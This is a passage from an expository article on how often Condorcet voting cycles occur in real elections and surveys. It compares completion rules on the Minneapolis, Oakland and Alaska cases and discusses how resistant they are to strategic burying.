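Other counts of political ballots give similar results. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports that 13 of 1,171 contests, or 1.1 per cent, had no Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, find a Condorcet winner in more than 99 per cent of American, Australian and Scottish contests. But they first used instant runoff to reduce each contest to three candidates, which can eliminate a cycle or the original Condorcet winner. These studies also share many ballots,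 so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate data.

### One cycle in 253 surveys

Peru's 2011 presidential election was the exception in the national surveys. The raw answers contain a cycle, but this may be only because of who happened to respond. When Barbaro and Kurella gave more weight to under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared and Alejandro Toledo became the likely Condorcet winner.

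They also tested how much each result depended on the particular people interviewed, by resampling every survey 10,000 times. Each resample drew as many respondents at random as the original survey had, and could include the same person more than once. About a quarter of the unweighted Peruvian resamples contained a cycle, but none of the weighted ones did. Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent of the weighted resamples.

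Only some of the surveys had weights, and weighting did not always remove cycles. For Croatia's 2007 election, it produced cycles in 11.4 per cent of the resamples. But in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections and 34 of the 41 presidential ones, none of the 10,000 unweighted resamples had a cycle.

It can be uncertain who the Condorcet winner is even when there is no real doubt that one exists. In the survey of Germany's 2013 election, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats, and 772 preferred the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats were the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the resamples, and the Christian Democrats were in the rest. The Greens, in third place, were too far behind the Christian Democrats to complete a cycle.

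Harmless cycles, in which every party or candidate loses to a Condorcet winner outside the cycle, are also rare. The 253 surveys contain 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates, and Barbaro and Kurella found a cycle in only five. One was the Peruvian cycle, and the other four were harmless. McCune and McCune also identify harmless cycles in real ballots, from the 2021 New York City council primaries in districts 27 and 32.

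In their analysis of surveys, Barbaro and Kurella treat each country as a single constituency and, for parliamentary elections, compare parties rather than candidates, so they could not detect a cycle among local candidates. Finding no cycles in 212 elections also does not mean that the true rate is zero. If one parliamentary election in a hundred had a cycle, a sample of that size would still have about a 12 per cent chance of containing none.

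### Small electorates and tied matches

Among Todd and Volić's four collections, those with more voters per contest on average also have fewer candidates. The averages therefore can't show whether having more voters or having fewer candidates makes a Condorcet winner more likely.

The online polls give better evidence about the effect of the number of voters. Andrew Myers, who runs CIVS, studied its non-political polls in 2024. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, he found a Condorcet winner in 83 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes and 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300.

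Size alone can make a large difference, although polls that attract 300 voters may also differ from small ones in other ways, such as their subject or the number of options. Suppose each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of preferring A to B. With ten voters, A fails to beat B 37 per cent of the time, and more than half of those failures are ties. With 300 voters, A fails only about three times in 10,000. A favourite among nine options has to win eight such matches, so in a small electorate it has many opportunities to fall short by chance.

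This explanation works only if the voters as a group have a real favourite. Under impartial culture, there is no such favourite, so adding voters would not make a Condorcet winner more likely. The high figure for large polls is therefore evidence that groups of voters usually have a favourite, even when the subject is not political.

In small groups, ties are often the reason there is no Condorcet winner. Boehmer and Schaar gave every election 30 voters, an even number, so matches could be tied. In 86 per cent of the elections, one candidate beat all the others. In another 8 per cent, no candidate did, but at least one tied a match and lost none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every candidate lost at least one match. Ties therefore accounted for more than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner.

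Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles in the online polls, so the 26.4 per cent without a Condorcet winner is an upper limit on the share caused by a cycle, which could be much lower. They mark two of the 14 Scottish contests without a Condorcet winner as ties. If those two had no cycle at the top, the Scottish rate for cycles is 12 in 1,070, or 1.1 per cent.

### Scottish councils and the number of candidates

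The Scottish contests had more candidates and far fewer voters than the American ones, which may explain why they more often lacked a Condorcet winner. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) reports a median of 4,863 voters and a range of 661 to 14,207. But another difference is that most Scottish voters were filling three or four seats at once.

A party that hopes to win several seats often nominates several candidates. McCune and Wilson consider ballots from such contests fundamentally different from those for a single office, and they also analyse a version of the Scottish data that keeps only one candidate per party. A cycle may also matter less when there are several seats. In the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire in 2022, three candidates formed a cycle, and each beat all five other candidates. Those three candidates won the ward's three seats.

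Many Scottish voters rank only a few candidates. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) suggests that these incomplete ballots probably make another voting paradox, the failure of monotonicity, rarer than models with complete ballots predict, but the size of the effect is unknown. Incomplete ballots could make cycles either more or less common, because the missing rankings might have strengthened a narrow head-to-head win or reversed it.

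The same question arises for one of the two American exceptions, the 2021 Minneapolis council race, where voters could not rank all five candidates. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), the cycle might have disappeared if they had been able to. The Oakland race was the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank everyone.

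These political datasets combine contests with different numbers of candidates. The Netflix study is unusual in reporting elections with exactly four. Mattei and colleagues examined 11,362,358 four-film elections and found 16,401 with a cycle that includes the top film but not all four, and 5,402 with a cycle through all four. Together these are at most 0.19 per cent of the elections, compared with 17.5 per cent under impartial culture.

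The film ratings also have a different mix of cycles from impartial culture, under which four-way cycles are slightly more common than three-way cycles whose members all beat the fourth candidate. In the film ratings, three-way cycles at the top are two to three times as common as four-way cycles, depending on whether the count of three-way cycles includes the four-way ones. If elections for office are similar, a four-candidate election without a Condorcet winner will usually have three candidates with one loss each, so a rule that counts wins first will usually need to break a three-way tie.

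There are reasons not to apply the Netflix rate directly to elections. The paper uses only sets of films that at least 350 users had placed in a strict order, which favours films that viewers can easily tell apart. The same films and users also appear in many different elections, so the 11.4 million elections provide much less evidence than 11.4 million independent ones would. Elsewhere the paper says only that "> 80%" of its elections have a Condorcet winner, which is hard to reconcile with so few cycles. Comparable figures for five candidates alone do not seem to exist.

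### Why a rough left–right order is enough

Duncan Black's 1948 theorem gives one reason why political cycles are rare. It applies when voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be placed on a line so that every voter ranks them lower as they get farther from that voter's favourite in either direction. Voters may compare a candidate on the left of their favourite with one on the right however they like, so this is a weaker requirement than ranking everyone by distance. For any given order on the line, single-peakedness allows eight of the 24 possible rankings of four candidates and 16 of the 120 rankings of five.

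The theorem states that, if an odd number of voters with such preferences line up from left to right by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The other candidates don't form cycles either.

Large electorates never meet this condition exactly, because almost every possible ranking will have at least one voter who holds it. One unusual voter is enough to break the condition, but producing a cycle takes many more.

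Suppose three parties, L, M and R, are ordered from left to right on the political spectrum, and every voter ranks all three. If L beats R, R beats M and M beats L, then more than half of the voters rank R above M, but fewer than half rank R above L. Voters who rank R first belong to both groups. The only others who rank R above M have the ranking LRM, and the only others who rank R above L have the ranking MRL. The cycle therefore requires LRM to be more common than MRL. By the same argument, the opposite cycle requires RLM to be more common than MLR.

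If nobody ranks the middle party last, neither LRM nor RLM occurs and there can be no cycle, as Black's theorem says. But a cycle is also impossible if some voters do rank it last, provided that LRM is less common than MRL and RLM is less common than MLR. Here is an electorate of 100 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| LMR | 30 |
| LRM | 8 |
| MLR | 15 |
| MRL | 12 |
| RML | 30 |
| RLM | 5 |

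All six rankings occur, and 13 voters put the middle party, M, last. But each ranking with M last has fewer voters than its reverse, with 8 for LRM against 12 for MRL, and 5 for RLM against 15 for MLR. M beats each of the other parties by 57 to 43.

The same test works with more candidates. If a tournament contains any cycle, it contains a cycle of three candidates. So if every group of three has a middle candidate who passes the test, there are no cycles, even if the groups don't all fit on the same line.

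The surveys suggest that many real electorates are roughly like this. Barbaro and Kurella found that respondents rated parties lower the farther the parties were from them on the left–right scale, and that this effect did not differ significantly in strength between elections. Centrist parties were much less likely to come last than parties on either side of them. Foley and Maskin also report that preferences in partisan elections largely follow a left–right order.

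That order is only part of the explanation. Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying dimensions to account for the ratings in 49 per cent of the elections, and two in another 34 per cent. Voters clearly care about other things as well, but these seldom lead them to rank the middle party last.

### Two narrow margins in the Netherlands

The closest three-party contest that Barbaro and Kurella found was in a survey of 938 respondents on the 2017 Dutch election. From left to right, the parties were GroenLinks, the centrist D66 and the conservative VVD.

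| Match | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVD against GroenLinks | 376 | 368 | 194 | 8 |
| D66 against VVD | 342 | 327 | 269 | 15 |

D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks, so it was the Condorcet winner. Either of the margins in the table could easily change sign in a resample. In the German survey, a larger margin of 27 changed sign in about a quarter of resamples.

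But reversing only one of the two results in the table does not produce a cycle. If GroenLinks beats the VVD, D66 still beats both. If the VVD beats D66, the VVD becomes the Condorcet winner. A cycle would arise if both results were reversed while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks, or if both stayed the same while GroenLinks overtook D66.

Only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the ranking that helps to reverse both results in the table. Barbaro and Kurella imagine adding 16 respondents to the survey and note that practically all of them would need this ranking to reverse both results. The illustration leaves out the case in which GroenLinks overtakes D66. It also slightly oversimplifies, because a real resample leaves some people out, and losing respondents with the opposite ranking would have the same effect. Even so, cycles appeared in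 more than a small share of the unweighted resamples only for the parliamentary elections in Iceland in 2003 and Peru in 2011, not for the Dutch election.

D66 was the Condorcet winner in 2017, when it finished fourth with 12 per cent of the vote, and in 2010, when it finished sixth with 7 per cent. This is consistent with Black's theorem, because a party in the middle can win every head-to-head match with the help of voters who rank it second.

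Cycles can be rare even when candidates have no left–right order. Films have no such order, and Mattei and colleagues found only ten four-film elections in which the rankings were single-peaked or met one of two similar restrictions. Cycles were still very rare. If most viewers agree that some films are better than others, the better ones will win their matches by wide margins, whatever the reasons for individual tastes.

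Agreement of either kind was probably much weaker in Boehmer and Schaar's elections among cities. The voters were 12 measures of quality of life, and a city that does well on one measure need not do well on another. Only 37 per cent of these elections had a Condorcet winner.

### Missing winners without cycles

Earlier studies have reported cycles in national elections. In reviewing them, Barbaro and Kurella name two likely cases, Denmark's 1994 election (studied by Kurrild-Klitgaard) and the 2016 American presidential election (studied by Potthoff and Munger). Neither could have shown up in the 253 surveys, because the survey programme began in 1996 and its American questionnaires usually covered only two presidential candidates.

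These cases are a reason not to call national cycles impossible, but they are weak evidence of how often cycles occur, because researchers have more reason to publish a paper about an election with a cycle than about one with a Condorcet winner.

*The Core of the Party System* (Desai and Kalandrakis, 2022), which tested 1,176 parties in 196 election surveys, seems to contradict Barbaro and Kurella outright. In the version published in the *Journal of Politics*, Kalandrakis and Desai find a Condorcet-winning party in as few as 13.8 per cent of surveys or as many as 42.3 per cent.

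The wide range comes from statistical uncertainty. In the working paper, 7.06 per cent of the tests could not reject the possibility that a party was the Condorcet winner. That is 83 parties, or 42.3 per cent of 196. The higher figure therefore seems to count surveys in which a party might be the Condorcet winner, and the lower figure those with stronger evidence. Barbaro and Kurella count any lead in the survey as a win and then use resampling to see how secure it is. A party that leads all its rivals, but one of them by only a few respondents, can be a Condorcet winner in their results without passing a strict test.

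Desai and Kalandrakis also look for "core" parties, which no other party defeats. The published version finds at least one in every survey, and 26.5 per cent of all parties qualify. If the number of parties stayed the same, that is about 312, or 1.6 per survey. Two parties can both be undefeated only if neither beats the other. Many of the surveys without a Condorcet winner must therefore lack one because some matches had no clear winner. If cycles were the cause, every party would lose at least one match, leaving no core parties.

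Indifference can have the same effect as statistical uncertainty. D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327 among respondents who preferred one to the other, but another 269 had no preference. If a win requires more than half of all respondents, a party needs 470, so neither wins. The VVD and GroenLinks also fail to beat each other by this standard. With the same preferences, D66 is then no longer a Condorcet winner, although neither the VVD nor GroenLinks defeats it.

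Barbaro and Kurella tested the effect of indifference by repeatedly adding a small random number to every rating, which forces a choice between parties that a respondent had rated equally. Cycles appeared in more than 5 per cent of the repetitions in only four of the 253 elections. In Iceland's 2003 election, where many respondents had rated parties equally, cycles appeared in about 11 per cent of repetitions with ordinary resampling and 2 per cent with random numbers. Barbaro and Kurella attribute the higher figure partly to indifference, but resampling, unlike adding random numbers, also changes which respondents are included each time.

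Under the voting rules described earlier, a voter who ranks neither candidate above the other counts for neither side. D66's lead of 15 is therefore a win, and no completion rule would be needed.

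## How much does the choice of rule matter in practice?

Two rules that always elect the Condorcet winner can disagree only when no such candidate exists. Todd and Volić found two such contests among their 538 American elections, one for the Minneapolis city council in 2021 and one for the Oakland school board in 2022. Both had a three-way cycle, and in both the official winner would have won under some completion rules and lost under others.

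### Minneapolis, 2021

Five candidates ran in Ward 2. Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon and Robin Wonsley Worlobah each beat the other two, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin, by more than 2,000 votes. Anderson beat Gaskin, so the win record was 3, 3, 3, 1, 0. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the results among the three leaders:

| Match | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser | Margin |
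|---|---|---|---|
| Arab beat Gordon | 4,324 | 4,098 | 226 |
| Gordon beat Worlobah | 3,708 | 3,635 | 73 |
| Worlobah beat Arab | 4,056 | 4,037 | 19 |

Todd and Volić have slightly different margins of 225, 73 and 15, which lead to the same winners.

Minneapolis uses instant runoff. The count eliminated Anderson and Gaskin first, leaving Arab with 3,236 ballots, Worlobah with 2,879 and Gordon with 2,800. It then eliminated Gordon, the incumbent, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes. All four Condorcet-IRV rules would also have elected Worlobah, because Gordon had the fewest first choices of the three candidates in the cycle.

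Minimax would have elected Arab, whose only loss was smaller than any other candidate's worst loss. The rule that counts wins first and breaks ties by the smallest loss would also have elected Arab, because the three leaders had three wins each. Ranked Pairs, the beat-path rule and the total-margin tie-break would have elected Arab too.

The results above assume that a loss is measured by its margin. If it is measured instead by the number of votes for the winner of the match, Worlobah has the smallest loss, with 3,708 votes against Worlobah, 4,056 against Arab and 4,324 against Gordon. The match between Gordon and Worlobah had a low vote total because 1,572 ballots ranked Arab but neither of them. By this measure, Minimax, Ranked Pairs and the beat-path rule all elect Worlobah, the result Todd and Volić list for these rules.

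They probably used the same measure elsewhere. In West Garioch, the Scottish ward with a three-way cycle, they list Sam Payne as the winner under all three rules, even though Payne's only loss was by about 70 votes and the other two in the cycle lost by about 9 and 14. Ties aside, the three rules agreed in all 16 American and Scottish contests without a Condorcet winner. So in these contests, how losses were measured seems to have mattered more than the choice among the three rules.

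The Minneapolis ballots also show a weakness of Condorcet-IRV, which is that voters can sometimes elect their favourite by ranking her lower. McCune and McCune point out that if 80 voters who ranked Arab first, Gordon second and Worlobah third had swapped Arab and Gordon, Worlobah would have had the fewest first choices. Arab would then have beaten Gordon in the instant runoff. The cycle would have remained, so the Condorcet-IRV rules would have elected Arab as well.

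However, no completion rule could have avoided a spoiler. In a three-way cycle, the winner beats one rival and loses to the other, so the winner would lose if the beaten rival withdrew. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) notes that Gordon would have won if Arab had not run. If the rule had elected Arab, Gordon would have been the spoiler instead, because Worlobah beat Arab.

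### Oakland, 2022

The race for District 4 of the Oakland school board had only three candidates. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Resnick had the most first choices and Manigo the fewest. Alameda County first named Resnick the winner, then found an error in its instant-runoff count and announced that Hutchinson had won by 256 votes.

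Hutchinson had the smallest loss, so Minimax would have elected him. The three candidates had one win each, so the rule that counts wins first would have elected him too. Condorcet-IRV would have eliminated Manigo, and Hutchinson would then have beaten Resnick.

Total margin would have elected Resnick instead, with 258 (557 − 299) to Hutchinson's 253 (299 − 46). *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) tested five versions of the Borda count on this election, and four elected Resnick.

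| Rule | Minneapolis | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff (official result) | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Condorcet-IRV, all four versions | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Minimax, by margin | Arab | Hutchinson |
| Most wins, then smallest loss | Arab | Hutchinson |
| Most wins, then total margin | Arab | Resnick |

With only three candidates in each cycle, neither election tests the harder choices that arise in a four-way cycle.

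### What simulations find

*A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research company Mathematica, compares eight voting rules in more than half a million simulated US Senate elections. It bases the simulated voters on the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. The simulations vary the number of candidates, the type of primary, the strength of party loyalty, the degree of polarization and how many candidates voters rank. The study measures how well each rule resists spoilers and how often it elects centrist, representative and majority-preferred winners.

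Condorcet rules, which elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, did clearly and consistently better than the others and differed very little from each other. Plurality and instant runoff came last on every measure. The similar results among Condorcet rules are not surprising, since these rules can elect different candidates only when there is no Condorcet winner. Those results don't show that the rules would agree in the few elections that have a cycle.

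Zhang and colleagues also report that only Copeland's rule was immune to spoilers. This can't hold for a version that always names one winner, because the candidates in a three-way cycle tie on wins, and whichever one the tie-break picks, one of the other two is a spoiler, as in Minneapolis. The simulations also left out strategic behaviour by voters and candidates, where Condorcet rules differ most.

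*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) did include strategic voting. They tested 54 rules on three-candidate elections from six sources, including surveys in which Germans rated politicians. They counted a rule as resistant in an election if no group of voters who all preferred another candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots. They also recorded how often each rule, with honest ballots, elected the candidate with the highest total rating. The table gives the results for the German surveys.

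| Rule | Resistant to strategy | Elects the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet-IRV | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Instant runoff | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Baldwin | 84.4% | 95.2% |
| Black | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Borda count | 62.3% | 95.4% |

With honest voters, the Condorcet rules' scores in the last column differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But by voting dishonestly, a group could change the result in its favour in 2 per cent of elections under Condorcet-IRV, 15 per cent under Minimax and 23 per cent under Black's rule. So the completion rule can matter even if honest voters would rarely need it, because it determines whether anyone has a reason to create a cycle.

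### How voters could create a cycle

The usual method is called burying: voters rank their favourite's strongest rival below a candidate they like even less. Suppose 100 voters have these honest preferences:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| ABC | 40 |
| BAC | 25 |
| BCA | 10 |
| CBA | 25 |

B beats A by 60 to 40 and beats C by 75 to 25, so B is the Condorcet winner. A beats C by 65 to 35. A's supporters cannot overturn B's win over A, because they already rank A first and the other voters rank B above A. But they can make B lose to C by voting ACB instead of ABC.

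| Match | Honest ballots | After all 40 bury B |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B by 20 | B by 20 |
| A against C | A by 30 | A by 30 |
| B against C | B by 50 | C by 30 |

The ballots now contain a cycle in which A has the smallest loss, so A wins under Minimax and the other rules based on the smallest loss. With three candidates, these include Ranked Pairs and the beat-path rule. Black's rule also elects A, who has the highest total margin. Baldwin's rule removes B first and then elects A.

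Condorcet-IRV still elects B. C has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. C's 25 ballots then go to B, who beats A by 60 to 40. A's supporters had already ranked B below A, so moving B lower could not take first choices from B. Green-Armytage gives this as the reason burying seldom works against the Condorcet-IRV rules. Burying can trigger the instant-runoff stage, but it usually can't change who wins there.

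Even under Minimax, the plan needs at least 36 of A's 40 supporters to bury B, because only then is B's loss to C larger than A's loss to B. If fewer than 25 do, B still beats C and remains the Condorcet winner.

Burying also risks retaliation. If the 25 BAC voters respond by voting BCA, C beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. C is then the Condorcet winner on the ballots, so every Condorcet rule, including the Condorcet-IRV rules, must elect C, even though C would have lost to both A and B on honest ballots. Instant runoff would still have removed C and elected B, because burying cannot help a voter's favourite under that rule.

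### Centrists with few first choices

Condorcet-IRV does not protect a buried candidate who has the fewest first choices in the cycle. This is most likely to affect a centrist with rivals on both sides. The effect appears in Green-Armytage's simulations, which placed 99 voters and several candidates at random in spaces with different numbers of political dimensions. The table shows how often a group of voters could change the result in its favour by all casting the same strategic ballot.

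| Dimensions | Candidates | Condorcet-IRV (Woodall) | Instant runoff | Minimax | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Four | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35.1% | 54.9% |
| One | Five | 48.7% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 73.2% |
| Two | Four | 10.4% | 11.9% | 35.8% | 49.2% |
| Two | Five | 18.6% | 20.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| Four | Four | 3.1% | 4.4% | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| Four | Five | 4.8% | 6.8% | 41.3% | 59.9% |

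With four dimensions, Condorcet-IRV is far more resistant than Minimax, but on a single left–right line its advantage nearly disappears. Real electorates seem to lie between these cases. Barbaro and Kurella found that most electorates needed two or three dimensions to explain how voters rated parties, although left–right position had a strong effect.

A real example is the special election for Alaska's seat in the US House in August 2022. Nick Begich, a Republican, was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first choices. Instant runoff removed him and elected Mary Peltola, a Democrat, over Sarah Palin, the other Republican. Foley and Maskin consider what could have happened under a Condorcet rule. With honest ballots, Begich would have won. But suppose that voters making up 12 per cent of the electorate, who ranked Peltola first and Begich second, had moved Begich below Palin:

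| Match | Honest ballots | After burying |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | Begich, 46–43 | Begich, 46–43 |
| Peltola against Palin | Peltola, 49–45 | Peltola, 49–45 |
| Begich against Palin | Begich, 53.5–33.5 | Palin, 45.5–41.5 |

(The figures are percentages of all ballots, and the rest ranked neither candidate.) Peltola now has the smallest loss and wins under Minimax. Condorcet-IRV also elects Peltola, after removing Begich, who has only 28 per cent of first choices. Condorcet-IRV would have been easier to manipulate here. It elects Peltola as soon as there is a cycle, which a little over 10 per cent of the electorate could create. Minimax also requires Begich's loss to be larger than Peltola's, which takes more than 11.5 per cent.

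Foley and Maskin propose a completion rule for elections with no Condorcet winner. It gives each candidate a diversity score, which is the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, counting only rankings used by at least 5 per cent of voters. The candidate with the lowest score drops out, or, if scores are tied, the one with the fewest first choices. This repeats until one remaining candidate beats all the others. A centrist should do well, because voters who rank a centrist first may put either side second.

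In the Alaska example, Begich and Peltola score three after the burying and Palin scores two. Palin drops out and Begich beats Peltola, so the burying fails. But the result depends on the 6 per cent of voters who ranked only Begich. If 1.1 per cent of the electorate had ranked a second choice after Begich instead of ranking only him, that group would have fallen below the cutoff. Begich and Palin would then have tied on two, and the rule would have removed Begich for having fewer first choices. It would be hard to explain to voters why ranking a second choice after Begich could have hurt him.

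### The dispute over public elections

Foley and Maskin argue that Condorcet voting follows the will of the majority, favours compromise, and prevents candidates who should not win from affecting the result. They see it mainly as a way to reduce political polarization, since the winner will usually be close to the middle voter.

Past elections suggest the practical gain over instant runoff is modest. Graham-Squire and McCune analysed 182 American contests in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. Instant runoff passed over a Condorcet winner in only two of them, Alaska's special election and the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Even a rare failure can have large effects, as in Burlington, which repealed instant runoff afterwards.

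Foley and Maskin reply that such counts leave out centrists who never ran because they expected to lose. Their example is Ohio's Senate race in 2022, where Rob Portman, a moderate Republican senator, retired. They guess how voters would have ranked him against JD Vance, a Republican backed by Donald Trump, and Tim Ryan, a Democrat:

| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Ryan, Portman, Vance | 38% |
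| Portman, Ryan, Vance | 7% |
| Portman, Vance, Ryan | 9% |
| Vance, Portman, Ryan | 46% |

Portman would have come last in first choices, with 16 per cent, and instant runoff would have elected Vance. But Portman would have beaten both rivals head-to-head.

The example supports their point about who runs, but it also shows how vulnerable such a candidate would be to burying. If Vance supporters making up a little over 12 per cent of the electorate ranked Ryan above Portman, the ballots would contain a cycle, and Condorcet-IRV would remove Portman and elect Vance. Burying would fail under the diversity rule, because Ryan would have the lowest score. So a state that wants to encourage centrists to run cannot rely on Condorcet-IRV's good average record against strategic voting.

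Condorcet rules should also give parties less reason to limit the number of similar candidates. Green-Armytage simulated elections with five candidates and four political dimensions, and checked whether a losing candidate could change the winner to someone they preferred by withdrawing. This was possible in 25 per cent of elections under plurality, 6 per cent under instant runoff, and less than 1 per cent under Minimax or Condorcet-IRV.

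Some legal scholars who defend ranked-choice voting think that these arguments rely too much on how voters and candidates ought to behave. They think it is a mistake to compare the actual record of instant runoff with the predicted record of rules that have hardly been tested in real campaigns. They warn that under those rules, parties might tell supporters to bury a rival, and candidates might try to be everyone's second choice while avoiding clear positions. They also argue that Condorcet rules can't guarantee that a true Condorcet winner is elected, and could even elect someone most voters oppose.

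The example with 100 voters shows that they are right about the last danger, at least in principle. When both large groups buried each other's favourite, every Condorcet rule had to elect the candidate who would have lost both matches on honest ballots. A completion rule can't prevent this, because it applies only when the ballots have no Condorcet winner. It can only make voters less likely to start burying.

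Supporters can answer that burying is difficult and risky. In the Alaska example, about half of the voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second would have had to take part. Peltola led Palin by only four points, so if Palin had been slightly stronger, burying would have made Palin the Condorcet winner and given those voters their last choice.

There is some evidence that voters do not act on even obvious strategic opportunities. After the August election, Palin's supporters could have worked out that ranking Begich first would give them a better chance of defeating Peltola. The same three candidates met again in November 2022, with a fourth who received less than 2 per cent, and Graham-Squire and McCune found little sign that voters had changed their behaviour. Palin still had about 5,000 more votes than Begich. However, this is weak evidence that voters would not bury candidates under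 a Condorcet rule, because burying only requires changing the lower rankings, while Palin's supporters would have had to abandon their first choice.

Instant runoff has survived in real elections, while the rules theorists prefer have not been adopted. Morton (2025) draws a broader lesson from this in *The Australian Vote*. The record shows that instant runoff is workable, and Australia has used it for generations. It is weaker evidence about the merits of the alternatives because, as Foley and Maskin note, comparing every pair of candidates in a large election was impractical before modern computers.

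Both sides want more trials but disagree about where to start. The critics suggest private organizations and then cities, while Foley and Maskin encourage states to experiment. Small trials seem a sensible way to learn whether voters understand the rule and whether officials can count votes under it. But they may reveal little about burying, because parties have more reason to organize it when a Senate seat is at stake.

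### Four finalists in Alaska

Alaska is the most obvious place to try a Condorcet rule for four candidates, because its voters already rank up to four finalists in the general election. The finalists come from an open primary in which each voter chooses one candidate. The state now uses instant runoff to pick the winner from the rankings.

Alaska voters approved the top-four primary and instant runoff in 2020 and narrowly rejected a repeal in 2024 (Lopez 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). A second repeal, Ballot Measure 2, would have brought back party primaries and ended ranked ballots in general elections (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). It failed in November 2026 by 54 to 46 per cent, the system's largest margin of support so far (Huang 2026, *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting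 elections*). The state certified the election on 23 November (Stone 2026, *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts*). The system therefore remains the law, and using a Condorcet rule would require changing it.

Switching to a Condorcet rule would often make no difference. In Alaska's 2026 elections, the winner of the governor's race had a majority of first choices, and so did Peltola in the Senate race, with 50.1 per cent, according to *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026). A candidate with a first-choice majority is always the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet rule would have elected the same two people. Only the US House race needed a ranked count.

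For a four-candidate election, officials would have to publish six head-to-head results. Each precinct could count its own matches, and the state could add up the counts. A candidate who won all three of their matches would win the election. Otherwise two or three candidates would have one loss each, and the law could make the one with the smallest loss the winner. This rule takes two sentences to state, and anyone could check the winner from the six results.

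Minimax is equally easy to check, but in a four-way cycle it may elect someone who won only one match. Condorcet-IRV would change Alaska's current system least, but the six head-to-head results would not be enough to check its winner, because the eliminations depend on first choices and transfers.

The law would also have to say how to treat candidates left unranked and whether to measure a loss by its margin or by a number of votes. In Minneapolis, the measure of a loss alone decided whether Minimax would elect Arab or Worlobah. A Condorcet winner may also win a match with less than half of all ballots. Begich beat Peltola with 46 per cent because many voters ranked neither of them. Instant runoff has the same problem. Peltola won that election with 48.4 per cent of the ballots, and in 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 contests the winner finished with less than half.

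### Three finalists or five

Foley and Maskin would send only three candidates to the general election. Voters would choose between the two candidates in each pair instead of ranking all three. This makes the head-to-head results easy to report on election night and reduces the attention paid to first choices. It also lets a voter choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible on a ranked ballot. The ballot needs three questions for three candidates, six for four and ten for five.

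Under "Final Five" proposals, five candidates would advance to a ranked general election. Officials would need to publish ten head-to-head results instead of the six needed for four candidates, and voters would need space for at least four rankings to give a complete order. Minneapolis allowed only three rankings, so its five-candidate race could not record every voter's full preferences.

The completion rule would also be harder to explain. The law would have to specify whether a candidate with more wins than anyone else is elected automatically despite having lost a match, and which loss counts in the rare case where all five candidates have two losses each.
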